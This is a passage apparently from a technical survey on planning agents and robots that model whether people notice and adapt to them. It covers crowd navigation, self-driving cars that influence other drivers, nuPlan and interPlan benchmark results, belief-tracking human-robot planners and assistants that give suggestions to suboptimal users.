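With γ at 0.1 meters, the radius grows by 9 centimeters after every miss and shrinks by 1 centimeter after every hit. It holds steady when one prediction in ten misses, so the circle ends up containing the person about 90 percent of the time. The circles grow when people move unpredictably, perhaps because they are reacting to the robot. The robot's cost function includes only the circles for the next two steps, which also keeps uncertainty about later steps from blocking the whole floor.

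A cost limit sets how far the robot may intrude into the circles over a whole run. With people who ignore the robot, the results were:

| Cost limit | Reached the goal | Collided | Time | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 97.0% | 2.8% | 18.5 s | 25.2 m |
| 0.6 | 96.7% | 3.0% | 16.2 s | 23.0 m |
| 0.8 | 94.6% | 5.4% | 13.6 s | 20.3 m |
| 1.2 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 13.0 s | 19.5 m |

The strictest robot takes 43 percent longer than the least strict and has fewer than half as many collisions. Raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.6 saves more than two seconds and adds hardly any collisions, but the next increase saves about as much time and raises the collision rate from 3.0 to 5.4 percent. Yao and colleagues recommend keeping the limit as low as training allows.

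All of these robots take detours to stay safe, and some of those detours would be unnecessary if people were willing to move over. The simulation can't show how much time a robot could save by relying on such people to move only when it saw them looking.

### Cars that plan for other drivers' reactions

Cars that predict the traffic and then avoid it have a similar problem. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that such cars drive defensively and in ways that other people find hard to read. They propose that a car should instead choose its actions with their effect on human drivers in mind.

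Suppose a self-driving car is moving at 12 meters per second and needs to change lanes. In the next lane, 10 meters behind the car, a woman is driving at 15 meters per second. If she keeps her speed, she closes the distance in 3.3 seconds, so a car whose model assumes she won't react lets her pass and moves in behind her. But if she brakes gently, slowing by 1 meter per second each second, she matches the car's speed after three seconds and is still 5.5 meters behind. A car that predicts this braking can move in ahead of her.

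In the formal version, the car chooses its actions u_R to maximize

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where x is the present situation, R_R is the car's reward and u_H* is what the driver will do in response. The model assumes that she picks whatever is best for her own reward, given what the car does. This makes it a leader-follower game, as *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, describes it. The car moves first in the calculation and she adapts.

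The person in this model is only partly aware of the car. She reacts to its movements but doesn't try to influence it, for instance by closing a gap to make the car give up. Her response therefore follows a fixed rule that the car can calculate, and still only the car makes plans.

The car produced several maneuvers that nobody had programmed. In one, it blocked two lanes to get a driver to switch to a third. In another, it backed up slightly at an intersection, which prompted the human driver to go first. In a user study, Sadigh and colleagues found that the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned.

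The plan's safety depends on the prediction that the woman in the next lane will respond. If she is reading a message when the car pulls out, she has 3.3 seconds to look up. Yao and colleagues' visible robots failed for the same reason. A car can reduce the risk by edging towards the lane and completing the change only once she slows down, as human drivers often do.

### Traffic that cannot see the car being tested

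Researchers test most planners for self-driving cars in simulations built from recordings. nuPlan, a widely used simulator, turns 1,300 hours of real driving into 15-second scenes. The planner controls one car, and nuPlan scores its driving from 0 to 100 on safety, progress, comfort and following the rules. nuPlan offers two kinds of traffic for these tests.

In a simulation with *non-reactive* traffic, every other car repeats its recorded movements exactly. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. The pedestrians in Chen and colleagues' simulator behave as if the robot had never existed, but the recorded drivers could see the car that made the recording, so their replayed movements still include adjustments to that car, which is no longer there.

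In *reactive* traffic, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a distance from the car in front:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the distance to the car ahead, s* is the desired distance, and a and δ are constants. With a = 1, δ = 4, v = 12 meters per second, v₀ = 15 meters per second and s* = 20 meters, a car with 40 meters of free road accelerates at 0.34 meters per second squared. If the tested car cuts in 16 meters ahead, the car behind slows down at 0.97 meters per second squared instead.

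Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) report in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that even a human driver's recorded path scores 94 points among replayed cars but 80 among reactive ones. The likely reason is that the path fits the traffic in which the human drove it and can't adapt when the other cars behave differently.

Dauner and colleagues note that the replayed cars are unrealistically aggressive because they ignore the tested car, while the reactive ones are too passive and never leave the middle of their lane.

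Some developers still prefer to train on replayed traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) does so because it scores the learning car by its distance from an expert human driver's path. If the surrounding cars reacted to the learning car, the situation would soon differ from the one the expert faced, and the expert's path would no longer be a good example.

### When a simple forecast is enough

Dauner and colleagues' own planner, PDM-Closed, assumes that every car and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction for the next eight seconds. It makes a plan as follows:

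1. Pick the lane that leads to the destination.
2. Draw up 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds, from 20 to 100 percent of the speed limit, with three positions in the lane: the middle, one meter to the left and one meter to the right.
3. Simulate four seconds of each plan against the forecast.
4. Score the plans for safety, progress and comfort, and carry out the best one.
5. If even the best plan leads to a collision within two seconds, brake hard.

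On 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 93 in replayed traffic and 92 in reactive traffic, while the best planner trained on human driving scored 73 and 72. An extended version of PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The forecast helped, since PDM-Closed's score in reactive traffic fell to 86 without it. A forecast in which nobody reacts to anything was evidently good enough to achieve these results.

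It was good enough partly because nuPlan seldom requires anything else. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulation was at fault, for example because the car started off the road. In eight more, the simulated traffic did something absurd, such as running a red light. In 13, the planner made a basic mistake. Six were collisions with pedestrians, who follow their recorded movements even in nuPlan's reactive traffic, and four were collisions where two lanes merged, because the simulated cars ignore cars in the neighboring lane. None of the 51 scenes required the car to negotiate a lane change.

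Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes. The car has to get past building sites, accidents and parked vehicles, deal with people who step into the road as it approaches, and change lanes in light, medium and heavy traffic. Some of the other drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, and others only once it is completely in. The best planners on nuPlan did much worse here:

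| Planner | Common nuPlan scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 31 |
| The same with a rule for changing lanes | 75 | 31 |
| DTPP | 73 | 25 |
| GameFormer | 75 | 11 |

In the scenes that required a lane change, PDM-Closed never collided, but it also never reached the right lane. It cannot change lanes, so even a perfect model of the other drivers would not have helped. The result looks like the freezing robot problem but has this simpler cause.

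The other results in the table don't support reactive forecasts either. GameFormer and DTPP, learned planners that account for how other drivers respond to the car, both scored lower than PDM-Closed. A planner can have the right kind of model and still drive badly if the model is inaccurate in unfamiliar situations. On this evidence, interPlan shows that good nuPlan scores are a poor guide to performance in difficult traffic, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from non-reactive forecasts.

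The newer *RAD-LAD* (2026) supports the same conclusion, scoring 74 on interPlan. Its rule-based half alone nearly doubled the previous best score for a rule-based planner, which the paper attributes to lane changes, planning towards the goal and permission to relax certain rules. The other half uses a language model to reason about unusual situations.

### Newer tests with traffic that reacts

Several groups have since tested planners in both non-reactive and reactive traffic, and the results depend on the planner. *CaRL* (2025) found that planners trained to imitate human drivers score lower when the traffic reacts. Diffusion Planner, for example, fell from 90 to 83. PDM-Closed stayed above 92 in both, so its forecast that other cars will not react did not lower its score. CaRL's own planner, which learns by trial and error, scored 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic.

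In all these tests, however, the reactive cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which PDM-Closed also uses to generate its own plans. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with simulated drivers trained on real traffic. The ranking of the planners changed, most of all in difficult scenes. Rule-based planners lost their advantage, and learned ones improved. *nuPlan-R* concludes that the rule-based planners had benefited from the simple behavior of the old traffic. This result weakens the case for PDM-Closed more than interPlan does, because it keeps the same scenes and changes only the other drivers.

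Training a planner with reactive traffic seems to help a little. *SimScale* (2025) trained two versions of a planner on simulated scenes. They scored 44.4 and 46.7 on a difficult benchmark when trained with reactive traffic, compared with 43.7 and 45.6 when trained with replayed traffic, even though the reactive set contained fewer scenes.

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that, in the first second of a simulation, cars trained among reactive traffic did over 23 percent better than cars trained on replayed traffic. Between four and six seconds, the cars trained on replayed traffic did better, especially when they revised their plans every half second. Simulated drivers probably become less realistic as their small errors add up, whereas recorded traffic stays realistic. Training on half reactive and half replayed traffic gave the most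 consistent results.

Some planners now compute other drivers' reactions as part of planning. *Driving is a Game* (2025) combines planning and prediction by repeatedly computing best responses, so that the car's plan and its forecast of the other drivers can adjust to each other. This resembles improving one player's policy at a time in the off-switch game, where the search could get stuck on a poor pair of policies.

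The tests are also starting to include decisions that make sense only if others react. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts up to eight additional road users in each of over 230 scenes and specifies their behavior in words. In some scenes, the car has to decide whether to honk. Honking could never be worthwhile for a planner with a non-reactive forecast, because in that forecast it would not change where anyone went.

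Such tests need simulated drivers who react as real ones would. This is hard to check because nobody knows what the recorded drivers would have done if the car had, for example, turned right instead of going straight. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) measures how well simulated traffic responds when the tested car leaves its recorded path, by counting collisions, departures from the road and impossible movements. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates video of traffic responding to a car, uses collisions and the opinions of human judges when the car acts differently than it did in the recording.

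A low collision rate is weak evidence that simulated drivers are realistic, because drivers who always give way would also have few collisions. A car trained among such drivers could learn to push in. Liu and colleagues made their robot invisible to prevent this behavior.

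## Planning for people who may notice the agent and adapt

The planners described so far assume that people either ignore the agent or react to it in a known way. An agent that works with many people will meet some who know its habits and others who don't, and it often can't tell them apart.

### How likely awareness has to be

The three-row game, in which better information for an unaware person lowered the pair's payoff, is small enough to show how an agent could choose. The person sees the row, the agent sees the column, and not acting pays 0:

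| | Column A | Column B | Unaware person | Aware person who expects questions only in column A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 | ON | ON |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 | OFF | ON |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 | OFF | OFF |

The agent has two sensible policies, and their average payoffs are:

| | Unaware person | Aware person |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in both columns | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ask in column A, shut down in column B | 1/6 | 1/2 |

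Let p be the probability that she is aware. Asking in both columns earns 1/3 − p/6 on average, and asking only in column A earns 1/6 + p/3. The two are equal when p is 1/3, so the agent should ask only in column A if p is higher. None of its seven other policies does better at any value of p.

The threshold is below one half because treating an aware person as unaware loses 1/3, while treating an unaware person as aware loses only 1/6.

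The agent could also try to find out which kind of person she is. This would help most when p is 1/3, where the agent earns 5/18 without knowing and would earn 7/18 if it knew. The information is therefore worth at most 1/9 per decision. For a single decision, the time she spends on even a short questionnaire could easily outweigh that gain, but the questionnaire might be worthwhile before a hundred decisions.

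### Why she must also expect the right policy

In row 2, a user who knows about the agent says ON only if she also has the right idea of when it asks. If she thinks it asks about everything, she averages +2 and −3 and says OFF, just as an unaware person would. If she thinks it asks only in column B, she also says OFF. Suppose 60 percent of users know about the agent, but only half of those have the right idea of when it asks. The relevant probability is then 30 percent, and the agent should ask in both columns.

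The calculation also assumes that aware people keep saying ON in row 2 even if the agent asks in both columns. This could happen after a software update, when users still expect the agent to behave as the old version did. If aware people learn what the agent does now, they will say OFF in row 2 once it starts asking in both columns, and that policy will earn 1/3 with everyone. Asking only in column A is then better only if p is above 1/2. A designer therefore needs to know how many people are aware and how quickly they learn about a change.

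Her answers give the agent some evidence about which kind of person she is. An unaware person says ON to a third of its questions, and someone who expects questions only in column A says ON to two thirds. If p starts at 1/4, a single ON raises it to 2/5, which is enough to change the agent's policy, and a single OFF lowers it to 1/7. Because a single answer is weak evidence, the agent will often change its policy when the person is unaware.

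With a message from the agent, the person can respond well without guessing when it asks, as long as she knows what the message means. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair in which it always defers. In this game, the agent can ask in both columns and show her which column it sees. If she reads the message, she says ON in row 1 whatever the column, and in row 2 only when the column is A, so the pair earns 2/3. If she ignores it, the pair still earns 1/3.

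Most agents observe far more than a person has time to read. To keep its messages short, an agent has to work out what the person already knows.

### Keeping track of what the person has seen

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, argue that an agent working with people needs at least two models of each person, one of the person's own task and goals and one of what the person thinks the agent's task and goals are. A planner that assumes the person is unaware of the agent leaves out the second model. An agent that has the second model can behave as the person expects, or explain itself when it has to do something else. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that the same models help an agent deceive people, and that people can come to harm when they mistake a system that is modeling them for a simple tool.

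Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning on Human*, built a planner for a person who works with a robot but doesn't see everything it does. In one of their examples, a woman and a robot are cooking pasta. The robot salts the water and turns on the stove while the woman fetches the pasta from the next room. She may add it only when the water is salted and the stove is on. If she leaves before the robot starts, she can see on her return that the stove is on, but not whether the water is salted.

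An earlier version of the planner assumed that she knew about each of the robot's actions as soon as it happened, which is the opposite mistake from treating her as unaware. The new version keeps a separate record of her beliefs and updates it in four ways:

1. When she does something herself, she learns its results.
2. When the robot acts in the same room as her, she learns all the results, including invisible ones such as the salt.
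3. When she enters a room, she learns whatever she can see there.
4. When the robot tells her something, she believes it.

Before each action, the planner compares her beliefs with the facts. It ignores any difference that wouldn't change what she could do next or what her actions would lead to. If a difference matters, the planner looks for the smallest set of facts that would remove the problem if the robot told her about them. It tries each fact alone, then every pair, and so on. In the kitchen, the robot mentions the salt but not the stove.

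Favier and colleagues tested both versions of the planner on cooking and on packing boxes, with 512 starting situations. On average, the old planner found a workable plan in 21.8 percent of cases and the new one in all of them. About four fifths of the old planner's failures involved an action that was impossible at that point. The rest were deadlocks, as when the woman waited for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot. The robot had to say something in 62 percent of the new plans. In the others, the woman could see enough for herself.

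These results favor the new planner more than everyday use might. In seven eighths of the starting situations, the person and the robot already had different beliefs, which the old planner could not account for. The old planner always succeeded when their beliefs agreed. No people took part in the tests, and a plan counted as successful if it worked in the planner's own model. The robot speaks whenever a difference in beliefs matters by the planner's definition, even if the person's mistake would do no harm, so a real user might find it talkative.

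### When the person leaves the room

In the 2022 planner, the person is always certain of her beliefs, even when they are wrong. But someone who has left a robot alone for a minute usually realizes that it may have done something. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) therefore adds a model of what the person thinks the robot might have been doing.

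In one example, a red cube is on the main table and a white cube is on another table. A woman and a robot have to put the cubes in separate boxes, but it doesn't matter which cube goes in which box. While she is away fetching the white cube, the robot puts the red cube in box 1. The boxes are opaque, so she can't see which one it is in. If the robot treated her as unaware, it would have to leave to chance whether she picked box 2.

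The new planner works as follows:

1. For each step she is away, it lists everything she thinks the robot might have done. After two steps, the red cube could still be on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2.
2. When she returns, it removes the possibilities that she can see are false. The cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, so only the two boxes remain.
3. It checks whether her next action would work in every remaining possibility. She can't safely put the white cube in box 2 without knowing that it is empty.
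4. If the action might not work, it adds a question from her or a message from the robot, such as "box 2 is empty".

Because the robot can't choose her actions, the finished plan contains a branch for each of her possible choices. The planner can also delay one of the robot's actions until she is back. In a version that adds a yellow cube to the main table, the robot can put the red cube away while she is gone and hold on to the yellow one. When she returns, it puts the yellow cube in box 1 in front of her. Since cubes from the same table belong together, she can tell where the red one is without the robot telling her.

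This takes a lot of computing. If the robot has m options at each step and takes K steps while she is away, she may have to consider up to m^K sequences of actions. With three options, that is 9 sequences after two steps and 81 after four. Shekhar and colleagues report these planning times:

| Cubes and boxes | Robot's actions while she is away | Most possibilities at once | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
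| 2 cubes, transparent boxes | up to 2 | 4 | 9 seconds |
| 2 cubes, opaque boxes | up to 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 cubes, transparent boxes | up to 2 | 7 | 10 minutes |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | up to 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 cubes, opaque boxes | up to 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |

Transparent boxes make messages unnecessary but save only part of the planning time, because the planner still has to work out what the person might imagine while she is away. The planning happens before the task starts, so a few hours may be acceptable for a job that a factory repeats every day, but a robot that has to respond to something unexpected can't wait that long. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short face-to-face tasks.

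The planner also assumes that she knows what the robot can do and which tasks it has, and is wrong or unsure only about the state of the world. People who have just met a robot may well be wrong about its abilities too. When the paper came out, the researchers had tested only a simpler planner with users, so there was no evidence yet that people find the right box more often with this planner.

### Learning a partner from recordings

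Instead of specifying what a person believes, a designer can record how people behave with a partner and train a program to imitate them. Carroll and colleagues used this method in 2019 in Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking video game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fill a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can in 400 time steps. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, describe the procedure:

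1. Record pairs of people playing.
2. Train a neural network to predict a player's next action from the state of the kitchen.
3. Put this imitation in the kitchen as a partner whose policy never changes, and train the agent by trial and error to earn as much as possible with it.

The result is an approximate best response to the imitation. The recordings show people cooking with someone else, so the imitation reflects awareness of a partner, but it never adapts to this particular one. A real player might notice after a few soups that the agent always fetches the onions and stop fetching them herself, while the imitation keeps going for onions as often as the recorded players did in the same situation.

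Training can also put the agent in situations that never came up in the recordings. The imitation's predictions are unreliable there, and the agent may learn to exploit the imitation's mistakes instead of learning to work with people.

Yang and colleagues studied how to get a usable imitation from little data. They tested their methods on a simulated player whose settings they had partly fitted to human games. It played one game in each of 40 kitchens, half of which they used for training. They then compared three models of this player in five other kitchens:

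- A network that started from random settings and learned from the 20 games delivered no soup at all when paired with a copy of itself.
- A network that learned only by playing with copies of itself was much better than any person. It never waited, whereas people wait about 55 percent of the time because the game runs so fast.
- A network that started from the expert player and then learned from the 20 games came closest to the simulated player's scores.

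The first and third networks predicted the simulated player's next action about equally well. The first did so mainly by predicting "wait" too often, which is usually the right prediction, but waiting never produces a soup. As in Milli and Dragan's record of nine cases, accurate predictions did not make a model useful.

The quality of the imitation also affected the agents that trained with it. When paired with the simulated player, agents trained with the third model scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. Agents trained with the first model did worse than the expert, which had not been trained on human data. This seemed to contradict earlier results in the game. Yang and colleagues explain that earlier imitations received a hand-designed summary of the game in 66 numbers, whereas theirs had to work from all 910 numbers that describe the kitchen.

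A poor model of people can therefore be worse than assuming that they play perfectly. In Overcooked, assuming perfect play does fairly well because people are mostly slower than the expert, rather than different in strategy. However, the expert often forced its partner to change course, while the agents trained on the third model kept out of the way.

Yang and colleagues used a simulated player partly because real users adapt to the agent, which would have made the results harder to interpret. Their comparison therefore shows how to get a better fixed partner from limited data, but not how much worse an agent performs when its partner changes.

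### A person who forgets

A model with few unknowns needs less data, provided it describes the person correctly. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a user whose odd behavior comes from a poor memory. She plans sensibly from what she remembers, and the assistant knows everything about her in advance except how fast she forgets.

In their simulation, the user starts in a hallway. An object in the room below shows which end of a T-shaped corridor holds the reward. At each step, every memory she has of seeing the object disappears with probability θ. The user's best behavior depends on θ:

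- With a perfect memory, she looks once and walks straight to the correct end.
- At θ = 0.4, she keeps looking for a while before she sets off. A single memory lasts three more steps only 22 percent of the time, but at least one of four equally fresh memories lasts that long 62 percent of the time.
- At θ = 0.7, she sometimes turns back to look again.
- At θ = 1, she guesses an end without looking at all.

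The assistant estimates θ from her actions. It keeps many guesses of θ and, for each one, many guesses of what she currently remembers. After each of her actions, it updates the probabilities of these guesses by Bayes' rule. In the simulations, the estimate's average error fell by 90 percent within 45 steps.

The assistant knows where the reward is. At each step, it can do nothing, remind the user of the object, which carries a small penalty, or tell her where to go, which carries a larger one. Through trial and error, it learned to leave the user alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. When θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and directions, usually just before the turn. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions, because the user would forget a reminder almost immediately.

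This user responds to help but doesn't plan for it. Zhu and colleagues trained her policies in the maze without an assistant, so she still goes to look at the object even if a reminder always comes in time. A real user might stop looking after a few rounds. The assistant would probably conclude that her memory was very poor and give her directions she doesn't need, since in this model only a user with hardly any memory doesn't bother to look.

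Learning θ in 45 steps is also easier than learning about a real person, because the simulated users forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed and the assistant knew the rules of the maze. Zhu and colleagues say that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic behavior.

### Advice that leaves people worse off

Many assistants can only make suggestions, which people are free to ignore. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that such an assistant can do more harm than good if it always suggests the best action.

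In their example, a user first goes left or right. Going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 and right earns 1. An expert goes right twice and earns 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and earns 0.5, which is sensible for her, because after going right she would choose at random and earn 0 on average.

An assistant now suggests "right" both times. She accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done alone. Her average payoff is

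(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α

She stays on the safe left side with probability 1 − α. With probability α she goes right, where she is worth α on average, because she earns 1 if she accepts the next suggestion and 0 on average if she doesn't. The total is above 0.5 only if α is above 1/2:

| She accepts | Always suggest the expert's action | No assistant | Best suggestions for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of suggestions | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
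| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The assistant does harm when it talks her into a situation that only an expert can handle and she then stops following its suggestions. If she accepts fewer than half of its suggestions, it should tell her to go left.

To find the best suggestions in general, the assistant plans as if she follows each one with probability α and otherwise does what she would have done alone. This is again a problem with a single decision-maker, like planning for an unaware person. Dieckow and Murena prove that the resulting suggestions never leave her worse off than she would be alone, as long as the assistant knows α and her own policy.

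If the assistant doesn't know them, it can start from a range of guesses and use her reactions to update them:

P(her action) = α × (1 if it matches the suggestion, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × P(she would do it alone)

Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If the assistant suggests that the inexperienced user start by going right, and she does, the probability that α is 0.8 rises from 50 to 80 percent. If it suggests going left and she does, it learns nothing about α, because she would have gone left anyway. With 20 informative suggestions, the assistant could estimate an α near one half with a typical error of about 0.11. This is far easier than training a network to imitate her, but it works only if one number is enough to describe how she treats advice. The bounded-memory model makes a similar simplification by assuming that a user switches to the robot's goal with a fixed probability.

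Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated users who walked to a target on a grid and were drawn to some landmarks and put off by others. In an environment with areas that strongly repelled the user, the assistant that learned about her did significantly better than one that always suggested the best route, at least when she accepted no more than 30 percent of the suggestions. It did about as well as an assistant that knew her from the start. With a user who moved at random and so didn't fit the model, it did no worse than the assistant that always suggested the best route.

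Performance on the grid suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. In the left-or-right example, underestimating lowers the user's reward more. If α is 0.8 and the assistant believes it is 0.25, she earns 0.5 instead of 0.74. In the reverse case, she earns 0.44 instead of 0.5. But only the overestimate leaves her worse off than having no assistant, so a low first estimate is safer for someone who never asked for advice.

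In the main model, α doesn't change over time, although people often stop listening to an assistant that talks too much. In another simulation, Dieckow and Murena had the user's willingness to accept advice decline and let the assistant stay silent. The assistant learned to save its suggestions for the points on the grid where they mattered most. They haven't tested any of this with human users, whose willingness might recover after a good suggestion or disappear after a single bad one.
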